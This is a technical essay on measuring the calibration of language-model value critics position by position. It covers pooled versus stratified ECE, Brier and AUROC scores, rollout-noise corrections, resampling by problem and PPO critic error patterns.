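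The proof requires every stratum to use the same bins as the pool. Suppose that at each position a model gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, and half of the prefixes with each score succeed. With a separate bin for each score, the pooled ECE is 0.3. If an evaluator uses a single bin for each position, perhaps because data is scarce, the average score in each bin is 0.5 and the ECE at every position is zero. A wide bin combines different scores just as a pooled ECE combines different positions. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that binning underestimates the true calibration error for this reason.

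### Errors that get lost in the average

A pooled score can make large errors look small even when all the errors are in the same direction and can't cancel. Suppose a model overestimates by 0.20 for a fifth of the prefixes and by 0.01 for the rest. The pooled ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048. If the smaller errors were underestimates in the same bins, they would partly cancel the larger ones, and the pooled ECE would be 0.032.

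An ECE of 0.048 looks respectable, and it is lower than any that Park and colleagues measured on MATH500, even after they corrected their main model's scores. Before correction, overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500, depending on the language model. Because the errors were so one-sided, I expect dilution to distort their pooled figures more than cancellation does.

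Pooling dilutes errors at positions that contribute few of the prefixes. If a value model scores a 5,000-token solution after every token, the first 100 tokens provide 2% of the prefixes, so an error of 0.20 over those tokens adds only 0.004 to the pooled ECE. Yet decisions about whether to continue a solution save the most computation when made early. Problems that the completer almost always or almost never solves dilute early errors further, because they contribute long runs of prefixes that are easy to score.

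Much the same problem arises in image classification, where one common metric computes an ECE for each class from the probabilities the classifier gives that class, then averages over classes. Each image in the ImageNet data set has one correct class and 999 wrong ones, most of which get a probability close to zero. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that the metric then mostly measures whether probabilities near zero are calibrated.

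### Skill borrowed from other positions

Brier scores and AUROC can mislead in a different way. Suppose half of the prefixes are early and half are late, and half of each group succeed. A model assigns 0.5 to every early prefix and the correct value, 0 or 1, to every late one. Its Brier score is 0.25 on early prefixes and 0 on late ones, so its pooled score is 0.125, half that of a model that always predicts 0.5.

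The pooled AUROC looks even better. Drawing one success and one failure at random gives four equally likely kinds of pair:

| Success from | Failure from | Scores compared | Chance that the success ranks higher, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early | Late | 0.5 and 0 | 1 |
| Late | Early | 1 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Late | Late | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The average is 0.875, although the AUROC among early prefixes is only 0.5. The model can rank both kinds of mixed pair correctly by predicting the outcome of the late prefix, without any information about the early one.

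Mixed pairs have so much influence on pooled AUROC that even a very bad early ranking would do little to lower it. If the model gave 0.4 to early successes and 0.6 to early failures, it would rank every early pair backwards and still have a pooled AUROC of 0.75. Mixed pairs also don't matter for many uses of a value model. Beam search, for instance, extends several partial solutions one step at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it compares only prefixes with the same number of steps.

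The early estimates of 0.5 may or may not be a fault. The pooled calibration scores are the same whether every early prefix has a true value of 0.5 or a better model could tell some of them apart.

Pooling can also make a model appear skilled when it has no skill at any position. Suppose 80% of all solutions succeed, but only 20% of those that reach step 20 do, because hard problems tend to need long solutions. An evaluator draws equally many prefixes from step 2 and step 20. A model that only counts steps can output 0.8 at step 2 and 0.2 at step 20. Its pooled AUROC is 0.80 and its pooled Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best constant prediction.

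The *Brier skill score* expresses that improvement as the fraction by which a model reduces the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, use it because a low Brier score is easy to get when the base rate is close to 0 or 1. The step counter's pooled skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Within either step, a constant forecast at that step's base rate also has a Brier score of 0.16, so the step counter's skill score is zero.

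### The same problem in weather forecasting

Meteorologists often compute one score from forecasts for many places and seasons. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) use a thought experiment to show how this can make forecasts appear skillful when they aren't. They imagine a planet with two small islands where the weather is impossible to predict. The best anyone can do is draw random temperatures from the usual range for each island, so a sensible skill score should be zero.

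They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures with a standard deviation of 1, averaging α on one island and −α on the other. Each day's forecast was the share of 100 random draws that were above zero. At α = 0, the islands have the same climate and the forecasts have no skill. At α = 1, the temperature exceeds zero on about 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. Forecasting those frequencies gives a Brier score of about 0.13, while a constant forecast for both islands gives 0.25, so the pooled skill score is close to 0.46.

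As α grew further, the pooled scores approached the maximum. Hamill and Juras point out that this also makes it hard to tell good forecasts from mediocre ones, since both get nearly perfect scores. When they scored each island separately, the scores showed no skill.

The step counter does the same thing with steps in place of islands, and the predictor from the first section, which outputs each problem's base rate and ignores the solution, does it with problems. The base-rate predictor's AUROC of 0.90 comes entirely from telling easy problems from hard ones. Dividing the prefixes by position alone does not remove this advantage, because each position still contains prefixes from both easy and hard problems.

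Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras made the forecasts random on one island and gave them a 0.9 correlation with actual temperatures on the other. They scored forecasts of unusually high temperatures with the *equitable threat score*, which counts correct forecasts of an event after discounting those expected by chance. They then tripled the spread of temperatures on the second island, which raised the frequency of the event there from 3% to 26% of days. Nearly all the correct forecasts of the event then came from that island, so the pooled score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, while the plain average of the two islands' scores rose only from 0.21 to 0.27.

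The effect was also large for real forecasts. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of forecasts for the contiguous United States, which predicted whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day. Pooling the whole country gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415. When they grouped locations into six categories by how often such rain fell, scored each category and averaged the results, the score was about 0.28.

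They recommend checking that a forecast based only on the climate scores zero before relying on any metric. The equivalent check for a value model is to score one predictor that uses only the step number and another that uses only each problem's base rate.

### Calibration within every group

Research on fairness led to a stricter definition of calibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that uses a community's average repayment rate as the predicted chance that each member will repay a loan. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they harm members who are much more likely than average to repay. The stricter definition, *multicalibration*, requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap.

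For a value model, the collection could include each position, subject and difficulty level, and their combinations. Multicalibration over positions would rule out the errors in the first table of this section. But it would not guarantee useful estimates, because a constant forecast at the average base rate can meet the same requirement.

Some measures of multicalibration also dilute a group's error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) multiplies each group's ECE by the group's share of the data and defines the error as the largest result. An ECE of 0.20 in a group containing a fifth of the prefixes then counts as 0.04. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst group's error without this weighting, which would be 0.20 in this example.

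Adding groups requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that for a fixed number of groups, the data needed to learn a predictor with error at most ε grows as 1/ε², the same as for ordinary calibration. If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the requirement rises to roughly 1/ε³ in the worst case, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four. A fixed list of ten positions therefore needs far less data than an ever-finer list of positions, subjects and difficulties.

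The groups also have to be recognizable when the model makes its prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of two cities with forecasts for ten days each. The forecast is an 80% chance of rain every day in the first city, where it rains on eight days, and 20% in the second, where it rains on two. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so it would be unfair for the first city's mayor to complain that its sunny days had a much gloomier forecast than the second city's.

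The same reasoning applies to positions measured as a fraction of the full length, which nobody knows in advance. In the earlier example of solutions that either succeed after two steps or fail after ten, V at the midpoint is 0.5 for the successes and 0 for the failures. Even a value model that outputs exactly these true values would have an ECE of 0.25 at the midpoint, because it would give 0.5 only to solutions that succeed.

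### What pooling does to a Brier score

Pooling distorts a Brier score less than it distorts an ECE, because squared errors can't cancel. The pooled Brier score is the average of the scores at each position, weighted by the number of prefixes there, so a model with a lower Brier score at every position also has a lower pooled score on the same prefixes.

The split between calibration error and remaining uncertainty changes, as shown below for the prefixes with a score of 0.7 in the opening example.

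| Prefixes | Brier score | Calibration error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (60% succeed) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Late (80% succeed) | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Pooled (70% succeed) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Pooling counts the calibration error as remaining uncertainty, because a pooled analysis treats the difference between 60% and 80% as chance. The pooled score of 0.21 also makes the early estimates look better than they are and the late ones worse.

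A single average can also hide the stage at which one model does better than another. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) predicted whether robots would complete their tasks and plotted the Brier score at successive stages of each attempt. They compared models trained directly on the final outcome with models trained to match their own next prediction. The two kinds did about equally well early in an attempt, and the second kind did better later. Several of the models trained on the final outcome barely improved on a constant forecast at any stage.

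Pooling can lower AUROC, because the pooled AUROC is not an average over positions. Suppose early successes get 0.9 and early failures 0.8, while late successes get 0.2 and late failures 0.1. The AUROC is 1 at each position, but every late success ranks below every early failure, so with equal numbers in all four groups the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Hamill and Juras accept that pooling can understate skill, although in their experience it more often overstates it.

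### Noise in small groups

Stratified scores also have a weakness, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and so counts chance differences between predictions and outcomes as errors. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have a measured ECE above zero as a result.

A perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.010 on 10,000 prefixes with independent outcomes. If an evaluator divides these prefixes equally among 20 positions, each position has 500 prefixes and an expected ECE of about 0.045. The stratified average is more than four times the pooled ECE, even though the model has no real calibration error. The inequality proved above holds for noise as well as for real errors, so a higher stratified ECE does not by itself show that pooling hid real errors.

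Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, found that noise dominated their measurements across many groups unless they gave the noisier groups less weight. Weather forecasters have a similar problem, and Hamill and Juras name small samples as a main reason for pooling.

Noise also affects some positions more than others. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the inflation for a squared version of ECE and shows that it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Ordinary ECE behaves similarly. A perfect model has an expected ECE of about 0.056 on 50 prefixes that all have a true value of 0.5, compared with about 0.015 if the true value is 0.98. With equal numbers of prefixes at each position, a perfect model would therefore appear to become better calibrated as solutions approach their end. If only a few solutions reach the latest steps,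 the small samples there can make its calibration appear to get worse instead.

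## How is calibration measured at each position?

To measure calibration by position, an evaluator samples solutions to a set of problems, cuts each solution at several points, and uses rollouts to estimate the chance of success from each cut. The evaluator then compares the value model's estimates with the rollout estimates at each position. The rollouts use most of the compute. Wang and colleagues needed about 5.9 million of them for an experiment with only 64 problems and nine cuts per solution.

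The result can depend heavily on how the evaluator defines position, labels the prefixes, treats unfinished solutions and calculates error bars.

### Four ways to measure position

| Measure | Known during writing? | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number | Yes | Comparing candidates in beam search | Depends on how the evaluator divides text into steps |
| Token count | Yes | Deciding how much more to compute | 500 tokens may be most of an easy solution but the start of a hard one |
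| Fraction of final length | No | Comparing short and long solutions | The length may depend on the outcome |
| Distance from the end | No | Checking how early estimates settle | The length may depend on the outcome |

Measuring position as a fraction of a solution's length is popular because it puts solutions of different lengths at comparable stages. But the final length is unknown until the solution ends. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plot their robot results this way, and this causes a problem in one of their benchmarks. An attempt there stops when the robot completes its task, and it counts as a failure if a time limit runs out first. The midpoint of a failed attempt is therefore always at half the time limit, while the midpoint of a successful one comes earlier. Elapsed time at the midpoint separates successes from failures, but only someone who already knows where the midpoint is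 can use it. Two of their other data sets avoid this problem because every attempt at a given task lasts the same number of steps, and in one of them the robot keeps moving after it has succeeded.

Another remedy for text is to run fresh rollouts from each prefix, since a language model can start again from any prefix. In the earlier example of solutions that either succeed after two steps or fail after ten, even the exact values had an ECE of 0.25 at the midpoint, because each value was compared with the outcome of the original solution. With fresh rollouts from the same prefixes, half of the rollouts from prefixes with a value of 0.5 succeed, and the ECE is zero. The fresh rollouts do not depend on how long the original solution was, although the choice of prefixes still does.

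Distance from the end has the same weakness as the fraction, but it helps check whether good calibration scores late in the trajectory come only from prefixes that already contain the final answer.

### Why late steps contain harder problems

Counting steps or tokens doesn't require knowing a solution's final length, but the solutions that reach step 30 are an unusual group. *Temporal Probability Calibration* (Leathart and Polaczuk, 2020) illustrates this *survivorship* effect with a game in which the first player to win five rounds wins. A game reaches its ninth round only if the score is 4–4, so the players are probably well matched and the winner is hard to predict even after eight rounds.

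They tested two measures of progress on the video game Counter-Strike: the round number and the score difference, which they had suggested might be better. Fitting a separate correction for each round number lowered the ECE from 0.032 to 0.024. Fitting one for each score difference instead raised it to 0.045, perhaps because a two-round lead means something different after two rounds than it does near the end.

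Solutions still running at step 30 tend to come from harder problems, so the success rate can fall between step 5 and step 30 even if no solution got worse. A model that outputs the exact values remains calibrated on these longer solutions, because each prefix already shows that the solution is still running.

A predictor that uses only each problem's base rate does not stay calibrated at later steps. Suppose a problem has a base rate of 0.7, half of its solutions finish within ten steps, and 0.9 of those succeed. Then only 0.5 of the longer solutions succeed. From step 11 on, the base-rate predictor overestimates by 0.2, which makes any value model look better by comparison.

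The martingale property requires carrying finished solutions forward with their final value of 0 or 1. This keeps the same solutions at every position but adds prefixes that are trivial to score. If half of the solutions have finished and each has a perfect Brier score of 0, the Brier score for the whole set is half the score for the solutions still running. Since only running solutions require a decision, it makes sense to score only those and to report how many solutions and problems remain at each position.

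### A Brier score for each position

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define the *sequential Brier score* of a value model f at time t as

$$\mathrm{BS}(f,t) = E\big[(f(h_t)-Y)^2\big],$$

where h_t is the prefix at time t and Y is the final outcome. To estimate it from N solutions, the evaluator takes one prefix from each and averages the squared errors:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{BS}}(f,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(h_t^i)-y^i\big)^2.$$

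The score splits into calibration error and remaining uncertainty at every position t, just as it did for a single set of predictions. Outcomes become less uncertain on average as solutions proceed, so even a mediocre model's score usually improves with t. The evaluator therefore needs something to compare the score with at each position.

The simplest baseline gives every prefix at position t the same forecast, the success rate b_t of those prefixes, and has a Brier score of b_t(1 − b_t). Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plot a similar baseline, using the average success rate on the training tasks. Some forecasts do far worse than a constant. For one robot policy, they used the highest probability that the policy gave to an action as a forecast of success, and its Brier score on new tasks was 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5.

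Results against this line convert easily to the skill score from the previous section. Gros and Devanbu mention that forecasters in other fields conventionally hope for a skill score above 0.05. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adds a second measure, log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does.

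A predictor that knows each problem's base rate is a more demanding comparison. The evaluator can estimate that rate from the other solutions to the same problem. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, describe this *leave-one-out mean* as a reference point for training language models, and note that on average it equals the value of the problem before any reasoning.

The mean used as a predictor should exclude the solution being scored. If it includes that solution, the prediction contains part of the outcome it is meant to forecast. With m solutions, its error is exactly (m − 1)/m times the leave-one-out error, so with eight solutions its Brier score is (7/8)², or 77%, of the leave-one-out score. The leave-one-out score is too high on average, because seven results give a noisy estimate of the base rate. For a problem with base rate b, its expected value is b(1 − b)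 × 8/7. Multiplying by 7/8 gives the expected score of a predictor that uses the exact base rate.

Before a solution begins, no value model can predict outcomes better than a baseline that uses the exact base rates. A model that still can't beat this baseline halfway through the solution has either learned little from the steps or is badly calibrated.

### One outcome or many rollouts

The cheapest label for a prefix is the ending of its own solution, but a single success or failure gives little information about V.

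Fresh rollouts give more. From here on, let K be the number of rollouts from each prefix and V̂ the share that succeed. The variance of V̂ is V(1 − V)/K, so a value estimate v has an expected squared error against V̂ of

$$E[(v-\hat V)^2] = (v-V)^2 + \frac{V(1-V)}{K}.$$

The last term is noise in the label, and even a perfect value model cannot avoid it.

| Rollouts per prefix | Noise at V = 0.5 | Noise at V = 0.9 | Noise at V = 0.98 |
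|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 128 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

The noise is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, which is often early in a solution. With eight rollouts, a perfect model would have an average squared error of 0.031 on prefixes with V = 0.5 and 0.002 on prefixes with V = 0.98. A plot of these errors by position could easily make the perfect model look poor early and excellent late.

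Fortunately, the rollouts also reveal how noisy they are. The average of V̂² is V² + V(1 − V)/K, so

$$E[\hat V(1-\hat V)] = V - V^2 - \frac{V(1-V)}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,V(1-V).$$

Dividing both sides by K − 1 shows that V̂(1 − V̂)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the noise. The corrected squared error is therefore

$$(v-\hat V)^2 - \frac{\hat V(1-\hat V)}{K-1}.$$

The corrected error can be negative for a single prefix, so only its average over many prefixes is meaningful. For example, if the model estimates 0.5 and four of eight rollouts succeed, the corrected error is −0.036.

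The correction requires at least two rollouts, because one outcome is not enough to distinguish a bad estimate from bad luck. With two outcomes y₁ and y₂, the formula simplifies to (v − y₁)(v − y₂). The chance errors in the two outcomes are independent, so they cancel on average, leaving (v − V)².

The same rollouts also give an estimate of the lowest Brier score that any value model could reach at a given position. For each prefix at that position, multiplying V̂(1 − V̂) by K/(K − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of V(1 − V), and the average of these estimates is the estimated minimum.

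Since the correction works for any K above one, it is usually better to use a limited budget for more problems than for very precise labels. Miller (2024) describes a similar trade-off for average test scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Large K is still worthwhile for studying single solutions or for publishing labels that others will reuse. Park and colleagues, for example, released their questions and prefixes with the estimated success probabilities.

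Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, would make the rollouts agree more. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior under study. A model that gives the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time will give it every time at temperature zero, so the rollouts would estimate a different V.

### Solutions that run out of tokens

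Most experiments limit the length of a solution and count it as a failure if it reaches the limit without an answer, so the limit is part of the definition of V. Wang and colleagues trained their models with a limit of 8,192 tokens and tested them with a limit of about 24,000. A value model that learned its training target perfectly could still underestimate success on the test, because more solutions finish within the longer limit.

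Each rollout should get only the tokens that the original solution had left, as in Bachmann and colleagues' experiments. If each rollout got a full new token budget instead, a well-calibrated model would seem to underestimate the chance of success near the end of the solution.

Discarding unfinished rollouts causes a different error. Suppose 50 of 100 rollouts are correct, 20 are wrong and 30 hit the limit. The success rate is 50%, but discarding the unfinished rollouts raises the measured rate to 71%. Reporting the share of unfinished rollouts at each position helps show whether a value model is wrong about the reasoning or only about the time left.

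### Error bars by problem

Scoring a 5,000-token solution after every token yields 5,000 squared errors, but they are not independent. If the label is the solution's own outcome, every prefix has the same label, so chance in that one outcome affects all the errors. Even with fresh rollouts from each prefix, neighboring prefixes are nearly identical and tend to have similar errors. Errors are also correlated across solutions to the same problem, because a wrong estimate of the problem's difficulty will affect the value estimates for all of them.

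Treating such prefixes as independent makes error bars too narrow. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering by passage raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34. On a test that asks the same math questions in many languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

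*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for the size of this effect. If each group has m members and any two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + ρ(m − 1) times what it would be for independent data. Wang and colleagues had 512 solutions at each position, eight for each of 64 problems. If errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 4.5, and the average over the 512 solutions would be only as precise as an average over about 114 independent ones.

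A method that works for any score is to *resample by problem*:

1. From a set of 200 problems, draw 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, keep all of its solutions, prefixes and rollouts together.
3. Recalculate every score at every position.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the error bar.

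Wang and colleagues followed a similar procedure but resampled solutions instead of problems. As they note, their error bars hold for a fixed set of problems. The bars show how much the results might change with new solutions to the same 64 problems. Readers usually want to know how much the results might change with 64 new problems, which the bars don't show.

Clustered standard errors also require enough problems, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum. With only 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Late positions can fall below the minimum even in a large experiment, because few problems produce very long solutions.

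When two value models score the same prefixes, the evaluator should calculate the difference on each problem and put the error bar on the average difference. This cancels out much of the variation between problems. By Miller's formula, if the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the average difference. (Miller describes the reduction in his worked example as a third, but it works out to a half.) Pairing also helps when comparing two positions in the same solutions. For simple averages, *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered and paired error bars from a table of results.

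### Estimating ECE from a few hundred prefixes

ECE is harder to estimate than a Brier score because wide bins hide real errors and narrow bins add noise. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) measured an image classifier's calibration with different numbers of bins. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

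*Equal-count* bins, which each hold the same number of prefixes, work better than the equal-width bins most researchers use, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. In simulations modeled on real image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that equal-count bins brought every binned estimate closer to the true error. The scores in those simulations were often bunched near 1, so most of the data fell into a single equal-width bin. A value model's scores near the end of a solution are likely to bunch near both 0 and 1.

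An evaluator can also subtract the noise. For the squared version of ECE, the correction is the one for rollouts again, with the outcomes in a bin taking the place of the rollouts from a prefix:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2-\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

Kumar and colleagues took an estimator of this kind from meteorology. They proved that the data it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected estimate needs data in proportion to the number of bins. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) also divides by n_b − 1 in each bin and gives error bars for the result.

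Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) treats the success rate in each bin as a draw from a normal distribution, calculates how much this randomness should inflate the gap, and subtracts that amount.

These corrections assume independent outcomes. If a bin contains eight solutions to the same problem, the true noise is larger than the formula allows for, and the corrected ECE will still be too high. An evaluator can avoid this by picking one solution per problem at random, calculating the ECE, and averaging over many such picks.

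*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* also proposes a method that adds equal-count bins while the success rate keeps rising from each bin to the next. This method was more accurate for models with realistic errors, while subtracting the noise was more accurate for nearly perfect ones. Even with the better method, detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 independent outcomes, and with fewer than 500, the test could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. An experiment with 500 solutions can therefore miss a sizable error at any one position. Sampling several rollouts per prefix helps, but less than sampling the same number of rollouts on new problems.

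### Counting solutions or counting prefixes

At a single position, each solution contributes one prefix, so all solutions count equally. If the evaluator groups positions into a band, such as 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, longer solutions can contribute more prefixes and therefore count for more.

If a 500-token solution has an average squared error of 0.04 and a 4,500-token solution has one of 0.16, the overall average is 0.10 when each solution counts equally and 0.148 when each prefix does, because nine tenths of the prefixes come from the longer solution. Wang and colleagues' formula for training a standard critic counts each token equally, so long solutions have the most influence on what the critic learns. Weighting by prefix is appropriate for evaluating such a critic, because reinforcement learning uses its estimate at every token. Weighting by solution is closer to the actual use when someone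 checks each solution once or twice to decide whether to continue it. Similarly, Leathart and Polaczuk tested classifiers on unfinished film reviews by cutting every review at five random points, so long reviews counted no more than short ones.

### A results table and how to read it

The table below gives results for an invented value model. The evaluator sampled four solutions to each of 400 problems, cut them at five token counts and ran 16 rollouts from each prefix. The base rates come from another 64 solutions per problem. Each position excludes solutions that had already finished. The ECE is corrected for noise, and its 95% error bars come from resampling by problem. The Brier scores average over single rollouts, so they include the chance variation in outcomes.

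| Tokens written | Solutions (problems) | Mean estimate | Success rate | ECE | Brier: value model | Brier: constant | Brier: problem's base rate | Brier: lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 (400) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 0.205 | 0.240 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| 500 | 1,600 (400) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.10 (0.07–0.13) | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 (360) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.06 (0.03–0.09) | 0.130 | 0.250 | 0.165 | 0.105 |
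| 2,000 | 600 (240) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.03 (0.00–0.07) | 0.085 | 0.240 | 0.170 | 0.070 |
| 4,000 | 120 (45) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 (0.00–0.11) | 0.050 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.030 |

The success rate stays at 60% while all 1,600 solutions are running, then falls to 25% once the easier ones finish. The drop therefore does not mean that solutions go wrong as they get longer.

At 100 tokens the value model overestimates success by 12 points on average. It beats the constant forecast, with a skill score of 0.15, but does much worse than a predictor that uses only the problem's base rate. The same is true at 500 tokens. By 1,000 tokens the value model does better than the base-rate predictor, so its estimates contain useful information about the solution itself. The base-rate predictor relies on 64 earlier attempts at the problem, which aren't available for a new problem, so the value model's early estimates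 can still be useful there.

The model's Brier score exceeds the lowest possible one by the model's average squared error against the true values, which is 0.060 at 100 tokens. If the calibration gap is about the same size in every bin, calibration error accounts for roughly 0.13², or 0.017. The other 0.043 comes from giving similar scores to prefixes with different values, which adjusting the scores alone cannot fix.

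At 4,000 tokens the ECE appears to rise from 0.03 to 0.05, but only 45 problems remain and the error bars overlap almost entirely, so there is too little data to tell whether calibration gets worse there.

Pooling all 5,120 prefixes would give a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.248 for a constant forecast (a skill score of 0.36), and an ECE of at most 0.09. A reader could not tell from these numbers that, for at least the first 500 tokens, the problem's base rate is a better forecast than the value model's estimate.

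## At which positions do learned value models err most?

The invented value model in the last table made its largest errors early in the solution. Real critics showed the opposite pattern in two studies, one by Kazemnejad and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues. Both compared critics with rollouts at successive points in math solutions and found that the errors grew toward the end. Other kinds of estimates follow different patterns, partly because researchers measure error in different ways.

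The critic studies report the average distance between an estimate and V, which differs from calibration error. The base-rate predictor, for example, stays calibrated even as its average distance from V grows.

### Errors that grow toward the end

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the error of a PPO critic's value estimates grew as solutions went on. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and measured the critic's mean absolute error at each reasoning step in a sample of solutions. They treated the success rate over 256 rollouts from a step as its true value, which gives a standard error of at most 0.031. Their own training method replaces the critic with the success rate over nine fresh rollouts, and the mean absolute error of that estimate shrank over the course of a solution.

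The second trend is just rollout noise, which shrinks as V approaches 0 or 1. With nine rollouts, the expected absolute error is 0.14 at V = 0.5 and 0.03 at V = 0.98.

Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization at early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. Their experiments with sampling temperature fit this idea. The nine-rollout method learned faster at higher temperatures, which make solutions more varied. Standard PPO did not benefit from higher temperatures and broke down at 1.0.

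But a critic could show the same trend by learning how hard each problem is and ignoring the steps. In the earlier example, V starts at 0.3, moves to 0.6 or 0 with equal chance, and then resolves to 1 or 0.

| Estimate and measure | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3: squared error against V | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.3: Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.3: ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
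| Nine rollouts: squared error against V | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0 |

The constant estimate, which is the problem's base rate, is exactly right at the start of a solution and on average furthest from V at the end, although its Brier score and ECE are the same at every position. Its mean squared distance from V equals the variance of V, which never shrinks as on-policy solutions proceed. A critic that underuses the evidence in the steps will fall behind V in the same way.

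In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for value estimates and found that PPO critics collapse to a coarse group average. In this kind of training, a group is usually the set of solutions sampled for one problem, so its average is the same at every step.

The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that memorized openings are not the whole explanation. They tested a new kind of critic on solutions to AIME problems, which they had not used in training. The critic could hardly have memorized how those solutions begin, yet its error still grew toward the end.

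Both teams trained their critics directly on the final outcome. The trend therefore can't have come from training a critic partly on its own later estimates, as some reinforcement-learning methods do, which can carry errors from one position to another. A bigger limitation is that Kazemnejad and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and a critic may behave differently on reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

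### Good overall scores and poor choices between steps

A simple explanation for large errors would be that the critic needed more training. To check this, Kazemnejad and colleagues computed its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in V that the estimates v account for:

$$1-\frac{\sum_i (V_i-v_i)^2}{\sum_i (V_i-\bar V)^2}.$$

It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which they take as a sign of a well-trained critic. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest measured value. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly.

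These results are compatible because explained variance is computed over all prefixes together. Suppose V averages 0.8 for prefixes from half of the problems and 0.2 for prefixes from the other half, and the possible next steps vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. A critic that predicts the average for each problem but ignores the step has a mean squared error of 0.01, so its explained variance is 0.9. But it gives all five next steps the same estimate, so it can't rank them better than chance.

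The value often changes little from one step to the next. In one eight-step solution about the vertex of a parabola, completing the square raised the estimated value by 0.2 in one step and 0.5 in the next, and the other six steps left it unchanged. A critic can miss most of the change in value in such a solution and still have a small average error.

Another result from Kazemnejad and colleagues implies that many prefixes were already settled. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured value. By that standard, the critic improved to 65% accuracy, while estimates from nine rollouts were correct 70% to 90% of the time. A nine-rollout estimate is always a multiple of one ninth. When V is between 0.1 and 0.9, at most one such multiple is within 0.05 of it, and the estimate equals that multiple at most 39% of the time. Nine-rollout estimates could therefore be correct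 70% of the time overall only if at least about half of the prefixes had a V below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Settled prefixes may exaggerate the difference between the two methods in the five-step test. If all five next steps are certain to lead to success, nine rollouts from each will give all five the same value, but a neural network will usually output five slightly different numbers.

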